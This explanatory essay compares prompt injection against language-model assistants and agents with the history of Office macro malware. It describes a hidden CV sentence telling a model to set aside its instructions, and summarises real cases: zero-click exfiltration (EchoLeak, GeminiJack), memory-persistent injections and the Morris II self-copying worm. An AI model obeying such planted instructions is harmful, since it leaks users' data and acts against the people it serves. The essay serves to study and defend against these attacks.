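# Prompt injection as the successor to macro malware: why instructions are hard to separate from data

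## What prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker puts a command into text that the software gives the model to read, such as a web page, an email or a job application, and the model carries the command out. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, puts this attack first for anyone who builds with language models, as David C notes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Office software had a similar problem from 1995 on, when macro viruses spread inside ordinary documents that could carry small programs. Specialists disagree about how well that history applies to prompt injection, and much of the disagreement is about how a language model processes text.

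### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number. In the Harmony format, which OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, the line "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight numbers: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13. The model takes in a sequence of these numbers, computes how likely each possible next token is, and adds one token to the end. It then repeats the calculation on the longer sequence until it produces a token that means stop. This sequence, called the context, is the only information the model has besides what it learned in training.

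The application fills most of the context before the model produces anything. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's instructions, which users normally don't see. The user's request follows, and then any documents or search results the task requires. In 2022, developers combined these parts by simply appending one piece of text to another. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes a translation service whose whole prompt was a fixed instruction to translate the following text into Spanish, followed by the user's text.

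Newer systems mark messages with role tags, special tokens that show where each message begins and ends and whose it is. In Harmony, OpenAI's message format, token 200006 opens a message, the role's name comes next, token 200008 starts the content and token 200007 closes the message. OpenAI ranks the five roles for cases where instructions conflict, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. (What most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message; the system message holds settings such as the date.) *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a tool tag as marking outside content to be used "but never obeyed". The tags are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the model learned in training how to interpret them.

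A tool is ordinary software that the application lets the model operate. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the developer's message lists a function that looks up the weather, and the user asks about San Francisco. The model produces a message addressed to that function, with the city filled in, and a token that signals a call. The application halts the model, runs the function and writes the result (sunny, 20 degrees) into the sequence under a tool tag. The application then passes the whole sequence back to the model, which continues from there.

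The message addressed to the function is called a tool call, and a language model connected to tools is called an agent. An agent can send, delete or buy things through its tool calls. Every tool result also adds text to the context, and when the tool fetches web pages or emails, a stranger may have written that text.

### A hidden sentence in a CV

David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. Suppose a candidate adds one sentence to the file, in white type on the white page, asking the system to set its earlier instructions aside and approve this CV for interview. A person who opens the file sees an empty margin. The application, though, pulls the characters out of the file and drops their colour, so the sentence arrives with the rest. The context then holds the following, in order:

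| What the context holds | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Standing orders: compare each CV with the job description and give a score | The developer |
| A request to score the attached file | The recruiter |
| Work history, education, skills | The candidate |
| The hidden sentence | The candidate |

The model receives the left-hand column as a single sequence of tokens, with role tags between some of the parts. If it treats the hidden sentence as part of the candidate's text, the score reflects the work history, and the output might mention the trick. If it treats the sentence as an instruction, it approves the CV. The application then passes the approval to the recruiter, who has no sign that anything went wrong. Willison (2026) mentions in passing that real job applicants now use white-on-white text.

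A role tag can mark the whole CV as outside material. It does not separate the third row of the table from the fourth, and it doesn't need to, because the candidate wrote both and has no right to direct the system in either. But the system cannot ignore the CV, because ten years of relevant experience should raise the score. The model therefore has to use the candidate's words as evidence without following them as commands, all while reading a single passage.

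### What tools add to the damage

As long as the system can only return a score, the worst outcome is an undeserved interview. Once the developer adds an email tool so that the system can invite good candidates itself, an attacker can use the hidden sentence to request other emails, such as a rejection letter to every other applicant. If the model complies, it produces a tool call with recipients, a subject and a message, in the same form as a legitimate one, and the mail software sends the email from the company's account. If the system can also read the recruiter's mailbox, the attacker can request that it send the other candidates' CVs or the correspondence about salaries to an outside address.

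The candidate's technique stays the same as the system gains permissions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. David C suggests estimating the harm by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an injected message could also spread as a worm, by instructing an assistant that reads and sends email to send copies of the message to other people.

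Security engineers have an older term, "confused deputy," for a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Here, the candidate has no right to send mail from the company's account but gets the scoring system, which has that right, to send it.

The usual precaution is least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the permissions its task requires. A program that scores CVs, for example, does not need access to a mailbox. Least privilege does not stop the model from following hidden instructions, but it limits the damage they can do. The protection is weaker for a personal assistant, which has to read mail and act on it.

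### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The first known report of the attack came from Preamble, a small AI security company in Pittsburgh. According to *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble told OpenAI about it privately on 3 May 2022 and disclosed it publicly on 22 September. In one early test, Preamble gave GPT-3 a list of sentences to label true or false, then told it to ignore its instructions and label a sentence about a banana as false. Jeremy McHugh, the company's chief executive, recalls in *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that the first name for the attack was "command injection".

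McHugh also thinks the weakness dates from January 2022, when OpenAI released InstructGPT, a set of models it had trained with human feedback to do what users asked. Earlier models simply continued whatever text they received, so on this account attackers had no obedience to exploit. That seems right but incomplete, because text can also misdirect a model that merely continues it.

The public learned of the attack in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he instructed GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, 12 September. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to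 repeat its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

In all these cases the attacker typed the text straight into the system, which is called direct prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in February 2023. In this form, the attacker plants the text somewhere, as in the CV example, and the model later reads it while working for somebody else. They demonstrated this on Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. Instructions on the page that were invisible to the user steered the chatbot. Emails, code repositories and images can carry such instructions too. The attacker needs no account on the system and no contact with the victim.

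Prompt injection can happen without an attacker. *Prompt injection*, a collection of posts by Willison (2025), describes a demonstration chatbot that a developer built to look up answers in the documentation of Willison's own software. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied in the character of a witty gerbil. The search had found nothing on the topic and returned the nearest match, release notes that included an example command instructing a model to pretend to be a gerbil.

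Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. In jailbreaking, a user tries to get a model to break its maker's safety rules, for example by giving out a recipe for napalm. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

The distinction matters in practice because a filter trained to spot jailbreaks checks for requests that are harmful on their face. An email with instructions for an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a certain address contains no such request. The instructions would be routine if they came from the mailbox's owner, and they are an attack only because someone else wrote them. A filter that examines only the words therefore has little basis for flagging the email.

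The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking is not settled. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow that jailbreaking can be one goal of a prompt injection, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role, such as the system prompt.

### SQL injection and its cure

Willison chose the word "injection" because of a much older flaw in websites. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. A site that looks up a visitor's account might build its command by pasting the name the visitor typed into a template:

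`select * from users where username = '...'`

The quotation marks show where the name starts and ends. If a visitor types a quotation mark as part of the name, it closes the quoted part early, and the database reads whatever comes next as more SQL, which could be a command to delete the whole table of users. As in the CV example, a program has combined its own instructions with a stranger's text, and part of that text has become an instruction.

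Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer writes the command once, with a placeholder for the name, and passes the name separately, so the name cannot change the command's structure. If a visitor types an entire SQL command into the box, the database looks for a user with that name and finds none. As David C stresses, this holds for any input, so the developer does not have to foresee particular attacks. The alternative is to remove suspicious characters from the input. The US government, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert*, advises that this approach is brittle, difficult to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass.

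Even a complete fix works only where developers apply it. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, which the US cybersecurity agency issued with the FBI, says manufacturers still ship products with SQL injection flaws after two decades of warnings. It cites a file-transfer program whose flaws affected thousands of organisations. David C is more optimistic about websites, where the attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, largely because better defaults spread.

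In 2022 Willison wished language models had one input for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he thought this was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with current designs. David C says that models have no internal separation between instructions and data to enforce.

### Counting successes

Because no defence against prompt injection offers the kind of guarantee that parameterised queries do, people who test these defences report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached. The rate means little without knowing what the tester counted as a success and as an attempt. Ye and colleagues, for instance, had agents summarise a web page that contained an injected command, and counted a success when the agent uploaded a file of secrets to an outside server. Across 100 attacks, ordinary injections succeeded 0 to 2 percent of the time against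 every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26 percent.

Some testers instead count the scenarios in which at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds. Willison cites a July 2026 test of Anthropic's coding agent in which all 720 attempts across 72 scenarios failed. If one attempt had succeeded, the success rate would have been 0.14 percent by attempt and 1.4 percent by scenario.

An attacker can also try many times. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real attempts are rarely independent, because an adaptive attacker watches how the defence responds and revises the attack. A success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker.

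## How Office macros became malware and what contained them

A macro is a small program inside an office document, and the office application runs it. Spreadsheets and word processors have offered macros since the 1980s to let people automate repetitive work, such as formatting the same report every month. From 1995, pranksters, and later criminals, used them to spread malicious software. Microsoft did not block macros in files from the internet by default until 2022.

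### Why people trusted documents

Before 1995, viruses spread in program files and in the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. A virus is a program and can do nothing until the computer runs it, so users learned that a data file could not hurt them. In early December 1994, a rumour spread that opening an email titled "Goodtimes" would infect the computer. The researcher Joel McNamara recalls in *Document Macro Viruses* that most experts scoffed, and the rumour turned out to be a hoax.

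Specialists had known for years that documents containing macros could carry viruses. Fred Cohen and Ralf Burger discussed the possibility in the 1980s, according to "Macro Viruses", a chapter in an O'Reilly book on malicious code. The trade magazine Virus Bulletin reported that Harold Highland told a conference in 1995 that he had written a macro virus in 1989 and locked it away after seeing how widely it could spread.

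Macros in Lotus 1-2-3, a popular early spreadsheet, could also copy themselves, but they never became a problem. According to Virus Bulletin's *Macro Viruses* (1999), this was because a Lotus macro could reach files only through the program's menus, so the user would have seen the infection happen on the screen.

### How one document infected the next

Microsoft Word let macros do more. They could open, change and save files directly, and Word ran some of them automatically. It ran a macro named AutoOpen whenever someone opened the document containing it, and one named AutoClose when they closed the document. If a macro had the same name as a menu command, such as FileSave, Word ran the macro instead of the command, as Krukov (1996) explains in *In the Beginning was the Word*.

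Word also loaded a global template, NORMAL.DOT, every time it started. This file held the user's default settings, and any macros in it worked in every document. When a user opened an infected document, its automatic macro copied itself into the template. From then on, Word ran the copy while the user worked on other files.

To spread, the virus had to copy itself into a user's document, but at the time only templates could hold macros. It therefore saved the document as a template and kept the .DOC extension. Word checked a file's contents and ignored its extension, so the template opened and looked like an ordinary document. When the user passed it on to a colleague, the cycle began again on the colleague's computer.

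McNamara built a working demonstration in December 1994. He put the macro in the Word file of the paper that described it, and it ran when a reader closed the file. It displayed a message at each step and did no damage, but he warned that the same method could delete files or email them to a stranger. He proposed that applications ask the user before running any automatic macro, with this prompt on by default. According to Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022), McNamara kept all this secret until somebody else released a macro virus.

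### Concept

That virus, Concept, began to circulate in July 1995. It had no destructive code. It displayed a box containing the digit 1, and a remark in its code said that this was enough to prove the author's point. It infected Word on both Windows and Macintosh computers, which made it the first virus to work on several systems, according to *MS-Word Macro Viruses*, an undated guide. The guide adds that Microsoft accidentally spread Concept in August 1995 on a CD-ROM it sent to hundreds of computer makers. Ducklin (2022), in *That didn’t last!*, recalls that Microsoft avoided the word "virus" and called Concept a "prank macro".

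In October 1995, Virus Bulletin listed the macro virus Concept in 5 of 138 virus reports. By early 1997 it was the most common virus in North America, according to a computer security association's interviews with 300 people in charge of virus protection at sites with at least 500 PCs (NCSA, 1997). Concept had infected 49 percent of the sites, and macro viruses of all kinds made up 80 percent of reported infections.

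The survey's 49 percent figure for Concept counts sites that found the virus, even if they found it only once among dozens of others. Check Point misreads the figure when it writes that Concept reportedly accounted for half of all virus infections by late 1997, and Tech Monitor made much the same mistake.

Even the 49 percent figure may be too high. In the survey's table, 34 percent of respondents named Concept and 15 percent said only "Word macro", and the 49 percent appears to be the sum of the two. Antivirus companies were among the sponsors, and NCSA warned that respondents' estimates could be off by as much as 50 percent. The overall trend is still clear enough, since macro viruses hardly existed in mid-1995 and dominated the reports less than two years later.

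### Signatures and the first warnings

Antivirus companies responded with their existing method, which was to scan files for signatures, stretches of code that identify known viruses. Scanners had previously needed to check only programs and disk start-up sectors. To check a Word document, they first had to find the macros inside it, and the file format was largely undocumented. Krukov compares a Word file to a filing system with its own directories and blocks of data. The companies had to reverse-engineer this format, and they had only recently done so when Laroux, an Excel virus, appeared in 1996. They then had to start on a second, more complicated format.

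A signature also catches only viruses that somebody has already seen. Macro viruses were easy to write and alter because their language was a form of Basic, which is much simpler than the code of earlier viruses. Virus Bulletin's list had 530 of them by April 1997 (Roll, *Big Macro Attack*, 1997). CERT (1999), a security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, put the number of variants at more than 1,000 by 1998. It advised that matching patterns could stop a particular virus for a while but would fail as soon as the virus changed. Attackers also found simpler ways round the scanners. In May 1999, infected Word documents turned up with the extension .RTF, which scanners skipped by default because the RTF format cannot hold macros.

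Word 97 added a warning much like the one McNamara had proposed. With the "Macro virus protection" box ticked, Word warned users when a document contained macros and offered to open it with the macros disabled. This worked against unknown viruses as well as known ones, but it left the decision to users, most of whom had no way to judge what a macro would do.

### Melissa

Melissa got past Word's macro warning with a plausible message. In March 1999, David L. Smith, a New Jersey man, posted an infected Word document to a newsgroup, promising passwords for pornographic sites. When a reader opened it and allowed macros, the virus first lowered Word's security settings so that no warning would appear the next time. It then used Microsoft Outlook to email the document to the first 50 entries in every address book it could read. Recipients saw a document from someone they knew, with a subject line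 that, according to CERT, announced an important message from that person by name.

*Special case* (1999), an excerpt from a virus survey, points out that many of the 50 address book entries Melissa mailed itself to were mailing lists, because several email programs put lists at the top. The first reports came on Friday 26 March, and by Monday the virus had reached more than 100,000 computers. One site received 32,000 copies within 45 minutes. Melissa also infected Word's global template, so it could later mail out the victim's documents, including confidential ones.

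Estimates of the damage from Melissa range from about $80 million to $1.1 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of "Melissa" Computer Virus Pleads Guilty to State and Federal Charges* (1999) reports that Smith acknowledged more than $80 million in damage in his plea agreement, and that the virus infected over a million PCs in North America. HSToday's *An $80 Million Cyber Crime in 1999 Foreshadowed Modern Threats*, an account of the FBI's investigation, gives $80 million as the cost of cleaning up and repairing computers. Check Point repeats the $1.1 billion figure.

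The larger number probably comes from Computer Economics' *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001* (2002), a table of worldwide estimates. According to John Leyden of The Register, the research firm estimated how many people had received a virus and how many computers it had infected, then applied standard costs for repairs and lost working time. The firm's spokesman told Leyden that the 2001 total was accurate but "not an audit", and declined to say how accurate.

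The two figures for Melissa can both be true, because the court figure is a minimum and the FBI account covers only cleanup and repair. The $80 million figure is still safer to cite, because it appears in a court record and nobody outside the firm could check the method behind the larger one.

Word 2000, which was new when Melissa appeared, had three macro security levels. Low ran every macro, and Medium asked the user first, as Word 97 did. High silently ignored macros unless they carried a digital signature, a cryptographic proof of who issued the code, from a publisher the user had chosen to trust. Under High, whether a macro ran depended on who had issued it, and users were not asked about macros from strangers. However, a signed macro could still be harmful, and the setting helped only people who used it.

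Microsoft also made it harder for macros in the global template to copy themselves into clean files. Ducklin credits this change with helping to eliminate self-spreading macro viruses. It didn't stop criminals who infected documents themselves and sent them directly to victims.

### ILOVEYOU

ILOVEYOU contained no macro, though people often list it with the macro viruses. It arrived in May 2000 as an email attachment called LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.VBS. The ".VBS" extension marks a Visual Basic script, a standalone program that Windows runs directly, so Word's security settings had no effect on it. The ".TXT" made it look like a harmless text file.

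Once a user opened the attachment, the script sent copies of itself through Outlook to every entry in the user's address books, whereas Melissa had stopped at 50. Science News' *'Love bug' lessons* (2000) reports that it also replaced certain files with copies of itself. Computer Economics estimated the damage at $8.75 billion, using the same method as for Melissa, and the figure is open to the same doubts. The script's author never faced charges because the Philippines had no law against writing viruses, according to Network Computing's *The 10 Most Destructive PC Viruses Of All Time*.

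Attackers therefore had a working alternative to macros as early as 2000. They needed only a file that Windows would run and a reason for someone to open it.

### The "enable content" lure

Macro malware declined after 2000. Check Point attributes this mainly to money, because cybercrime was becoming a business and macros were poorly suited to recording keystrokes or stealing card numbers. In 2010 Microsoft added Protected View, which opened a suspect document with its macros inactive until the user clicked a button on a yellow bar across the top. For a few years macro malware almost disappeared.

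Macro malware came back in the early 2010s because users had learned not to run programs that arrived by email, and criminals needed another way in. They also realised that the macro only had to download a full program from the attacker's server and start it, and that program could do the stealing.

The remaining barrier was the yellow warning bar, and attackers got past it by persuading readers to click its "enable content" button. They disguised the document as an invoice or a court summons and included a notice telling the reader to click the button to see the contents. Ducklin mentions that some added an arrow pointing at it. Tens of thousands of people clicked. The lure exploited no flaw in the software, so Microsoft had nothing to patch. Check Point calls it "CVE-0", a joke on the numbering system for known software flaws.

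People could easily recognise the notices, and from 2015 Check Point ran a system that used text-recognition software to find them. It collected hundreds of thousands of malicious documents, many of which had passed every scanner on VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with dozens of antivirus products. Attackers then began to distort the pictures slightly, so that people could still read the notices but the software could not. Check Point cleaned up the images before reading them and allowed for small spelling differences, which improved detection considerably.

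Martin (2016), in *Throwback Thursday*, reported that Office 2016 had gained the ability to block macros, at a time when macro malware was rising again. Administrators could now stop staff from enabling macros in files from outside the company, even if a document contained instructions to do so. The setting was off by default and needed an administrator to turn it on, which home users didn't have.

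Office files were still a major route for malware in early 2022. They made up 31 percent of the malware downloads that the security company Netskope blocked, according to IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022). IT Brew also cites another company, Expel, which traced 82 percent of incidents leading up to ransomware to macro-enabled Word documents or zipped JavaScript files. Expel combined the two file types, so the share due to macros alone is unknown.

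### Blocking by origin

On 7 February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would by default block macros in files from the internet. The block relies on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to files from the internet, such as downloads and email attachments. The label includes a number for the zone the file came from, with 3 meaning the internet.

Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes the checks Office makes when a user opens a marked file that contains macros. The macros run if the file is in a folder that the user or the company has designated as trusted, or if a trusted publisher has signed them. If neither applies, any company policy determines whether they run. If there is no policy, the macros still run in a document where the user had enabled them before the change. Otherwise, Office blocks them and displays a red bar with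 no button to enable them. To run them anyway, the user has to open the file's properties in Windows and tick "Unblock".

These checks don't examine what a macro does, so Office blocks a useful macro from a client but runs a malicious one from a trusted folder. Unlike with signatures, an attacker gains nothing by rewriting the code. Tricking the reader is also much harder, because the notice in the document now has to explain several steps. Unlike a language model's context, an Office document keeps macros separate from the text, so the reader can still read it when its macros are blocked.

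The block had gaps from the start. It covers only Office on Windows, and it misses files that the OneDrive program automatically copies to a computer, because they carry no mark. It also disrupted legitimate work. On 30 June 2022, a software business owner posting as akountourides complained to Microsoft about the effect on clients (*The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!*, 2022). About a week later, Microsoft told administrators that it was rolling back the change "based on feedback", according to BornCity's *Microsoft does not want to block macros in Office by default after all* (2022). Ducklin concluded that many companies depended on macros from risky sources and were not ready to change how they worked.

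The withdrawal lasted about two weeks. On 20 July, Microsoft employee Kellie_msft (2022) announced in *Helping users stay safe* that the rollout would resume with clearer documentation. Microsoft says the new rollout began in its main release channel on 27 July. Companies on the slowest update schedule got the block in January 2023, and Microsoft Project, the planning program, got it only in August 2024.

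### Where the attackers went

The best-known measurement of the effect is in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, published by the email security company Proofpoint on 28 July 2022. Attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. The figure is based on the number of campaigns that Proofpoint's researchers had analysed by hand, so it does not measure how many emails attackers sent or how many computers they infected.

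Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022) gives approximate numbers behind the percentages. VBA, in the first row, is the macro language that replaced WordBasic.

| Type of file | Campaigns in October 2021 | Campaigns in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with VBA macros | Just under 70 | About 21 |
| Container files, such as ISO and RAR | About 70 | Close to 200 |
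| Windows shortcut files (LNK) | Fewer than 10 | Just over 70 |

A container file packages other files, much as a ZIP file does. Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container but not on the document extracted from it, so Office could not detect that the document came from the internet. A shortcut file avoids the block more simply because it can start a program without an Office document. Proofpoint reports a 1,675 percent rise in campaigns with shortcut files, though a rise from 4 campaigns to 71 would produce that percentage.

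By these counts, attackers changed their methods but did not reduce their activity. The number of container campaigns rose by more than twice as much as the number of VBA campaigns fell, though the categories overlap somewhat because some containers held macro documents. The new methods may also have worked less often. Check Point had hoped in February that the extra effort of getting round the block would make some less skilled attackers give up, but campaign counts cannot show whether any did.

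The timing makes it hard to attribute the fall to the block alone. Proofpoint's figures end in June 2022, when users of the preview version had had the block since April but the lasting rollout to the main channel had not begun. Sherrod DeGrippo, Proofpoint's head of threat research, told Computer Weekly that attackers had started looking for ways round the block when Microsoft announced it. DeGrippo also thought that the brief withdrawal of the block in July had no notable effect.

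That explanation is plausible, but the data are limited. Microsoft announced its restrictions on an older kind of Excel macro in October 2021 and on VBA macros in February 2022. Proofpoint's data begin in the month of the first announcement, so they don't show whether macro use was already declining. A single criminal group could also shift the numbers. The group behind the Emotet malware, for example, caused a spike in Excel macros in March 2022. In *Attacks using Office macros decline in wake of Microsoft action* (Mello, 2022), Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary said that attackers had been diversifying for years and that the decline probably had several causes.

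No single method replaced macros. Proofpoint later described attackers who kept testing old file types and new combinations, and who copied one another's new techniques within weeks or months. By 2025, according to the security training organisation SANS, one of the groups Proofpoint tracks had turned to "ClickFix", in which a fake error message persuades users to run the attacker's command themselves.

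## The view that prompt injection repeats the macro problem

Some security researchers compare today's AI assistants to Word in 1995, because both are popular programs that follow instructions in the documents they open. They expect prompt injection to develop as macro malware did, including the appearance of worms. The causes of the two problems are closely similar. Whether prompt injections will spread as macro viruses did is less clear, because most of the evidence comes from researchers' own demonstrations.

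### Windows 95 and "promptware"

In *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, a Second Thoughts essay written soon after the August 2025 Black Hat security conference, Steve Newman compares AI agents with Windows 95 as a whole. Windows 95 let any program, including a virus, do anything to any data on the computer, because Microsoft had to keep programs from the early 1980s working. When antivirus companies began looking for program files that had suddenly grown longer, the Chernobyl virus hid its code in unused gaps inside the files. Newman gives an estimate that it infected sixty million computers.

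Newman thinks AI agents are insecure "for precisely the same reason". An agent that can do almost anything for its user can also do it for a stranger who gets text into its context. He describes the companies as playing whack-a-mole, adding a filter for each new technique. He considers the AI problem worse in one respect, because nobody knows "even in principle", he writes, how to move to a more secure design. Engineers already understood such designs for operating systems in 1995, and Microsoft eventually moved its users to one, Windows NT. NT had gone on sale in 1993, but moving everybody to it was slow.

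Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection has become a way to deliver malware. The group includes Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, and Ben Nassi, who has built several of the attacks the paper discusses. They object that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection understates what it can do, because SQL injection mostly affects one database, whereas prompt injection can use whatever the application can use, such as a camera, a cryptocurrency wallet or a command line. They call text, images or audio designed to exploit a model this way "promptware".

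The "kill chain" in the title is a security analyst's term for the stages of an intrusion. In the promptware version, the attacker's text first enters the context and then overcomes the model's refusals. It may next get the model to look for useful files and tools, save the attacker's instructions where it will read them again, and fetch new ones from the internet. The attack may also spread to other applications or people. The last stage is carrying out the attacker's goal, such as stealing data. Many attacks skip some of these stages.

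Brodt and colleagues applied this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Their abstract puts the number of attacks that went through four or more stages at 21 or more, their introduction puts it at 15 or more, and their table lists 22 such attacks. They also describe a steady increase over time, but the average number of stages per attack in their table rose from 2.7 in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 after that. Most of the increase therefore came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on only three attacks.

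The analysis shows that every stage is possible, several of them against products that millions of people use. It can't show how common such attacks are, because the group picked prominent cases, mostly demonstrations, and researchers have good reason to publish the most elaborate attack they can build. Only three of the 36 cases are in the category "AI worm".

Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, names his attacks after malware. His SpAIware (2024) planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so that they entered every later conversation. A month later, his ZombAI attack used the same memory to make ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new commands from a page on GitHub, much as criminals control networks of infected PCs. He has since shown persistent attacks on Microsoft's Copilot. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, his account of them on Embrace The Red, says Microsoft has patched the flaws.

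Michael Bargury, who demonstrated attacks on business agents at Black Hat in 2025, writes more bluntly that "prompt injection is malware" in mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). He was responding to Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, and agreed with much of Stuckey's account of the threat. But he thought that more training and giant lists of bad prompts would not help. People who accept the comparison with malware can therefore still disagree about the remedy.

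### Comparing the causes

Macro viruses needed a useful feature that carried out instructions in documents. The feature had to be on by default, run with the user's privileges and come with software that nearly everyone used. AI assistants meet these conditions to different degrees.

| | Word macros in the late 1990s | AI assistants and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Useful feature | Documents carry small programs that automate office work | The model follows written requests and uses documents as material |
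| What sets it off | Somebody opens the document | The document enters the context, because the user attached it or the assistant found it |
| Default | Automatic macros ran without a question until Word 97 | The model reads all the text, and no setting stops it from following instructions in documents |
| Privileges | The user's files and Outlook address books | Whatever files, mailboxes and tools the user or company has connected |
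| Reach | Word, on most office computers | More than 30 million paid Copilot seats by July 2026, among other products |
| How a copy is made | The macro's code writes itself into other files | The model writes the hidden text into its output |
| Reliability | The same macro does the same thing each time | The same text may work on one occasion and fail on the next |

Prompt injection most closely resembles macro malware in the privileges it exploits. Melissa mailed itself through the victim's own Outlook, and an attacker who compromises an assistant with mailbox access can also send mail as the victim. Brodt and colleagues point out that a compromised assistant can imitate the victim's writing style as well, whereas Melissa sent the same stock message to everyone.

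In both cases, the feature that attackers exploit is also useful, so companies are reluctant to remove it. Many firms depended on macros in files from outside, as Microsoft found when it tried to block them in 2022. Likewise, an assistant that refused to read outside documents would be of little use to a recruiter or an accountant.

For now, prompt injection is less like macro malware in how many people it can reach. The Copilot figure from The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* is large, but most Word users do not have a paid Copilot seat, and an infected document does nothing when it reaches someone without an assistant. But because prompt injections are written in ordinary language, the same text can in principle work on assistants from different companies, much as Concept ran on both Windows and Macintosh computers.

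The last row of the table has no equivalent in the era of macro malware. The Concept virus either ran or didn't, but a prompt injection can fail because the model happened to detect it or gave it little weight in a long document. The attacker cannot be sure that the next model in the chain will respond as the last one did.

### Attacks without a click

Macro malware from the 2010s needed a reader to click "enable content", but some prompt injections need less action from the user. At Black Hat in 2025, researchers presented 14 attacks on assistants that run on Google's Gemini model, using instructions planted in shared documents, emails and calendar invitations. According to Newman, the assistants stole information from the victim's inbox, connected the victim's computer to a video call and operated home devices such as a furnace.

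In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions for the assistant, which the victim didn't have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot searched the mailbox for relevant material and brought the email into the context along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put confidential data into the address of an image. The victim's software fetched the image automatically, and the request delivered the data to the attacker.

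Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim never clicks on anything the attacker sent. It still works only if the victim uses Copilot and the search picks out the attacker's email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak did not copy itself, so it is evidence about how easily an attack can start, not how far it can spread.

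Google's Gemini Enterprise had a similar flaw, GeminiJack, in December 2025. According to Brodt and colleagues, just sharing a document or a calendar invitation could trigger the theft of company data. They also mention ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's agents through an ordinary web form for sales enquiries. The attacker could receive customer records at a $5 web domain whose registration had lapsed but which was still on the approved list.

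### Prompts that copy themselves

A self-replicating prompt is a prompt injection that contains an instruction to copy the whole passage into whatever the model writes, along with another instruction, such as to forward some data. Copying takes no special ability, because assistants routinely quote and reuse text. If another model later reads the output on somebody else's behalf, it can follow the same instructions and copy the passage again.

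Such a prompt can cause an outbreak only if each carrier produces more than one new carrier on average. Suppose people use each infected report as a source for three new drafts, and the model copies the hidden text into half of them. Each report then produces 1.5 new carriers on average, so starting from one report, the tenth round of copying produces about 58 (1.5¹⁰). If a defence cuts the success rate from a half to a quarter, the average falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why an imperfect defence can help more against a worm than against a thief who needs to succeed only once.

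Melissa sent 50 messages from each infected computer, so it would keep growing even if only slightly more than one message in 50 infected another computer.

#### Morris II

Nassi and two colleagues built the first such worm for AI email assistants in March 2024 and named it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Morris II is a prompt hidden in an email, which the assistant stores with the rest of the mail. When the assistant later drafts a message, it searches the stored mail for related emails and may bring the infected one into its context. The prompt then gets the assistant to reveal personal data or send spam, and to include a copy of the prompt in the outgoing email, which the recipient's assistant stores in turn.

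The researchers also hid prompts in images. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* notes that they tested Morris II in a controlled environment, not on any publicly available email assistant. In real mail, many recipients would have had no assistant, and the search might never have selected the infected message. The tests therefore confirmed that the mechanism Greshake and colleagues described in 2023 could work, but provided little evidence of how fast the worm would spread among real users.

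#### AgentHopper and CopyPasta

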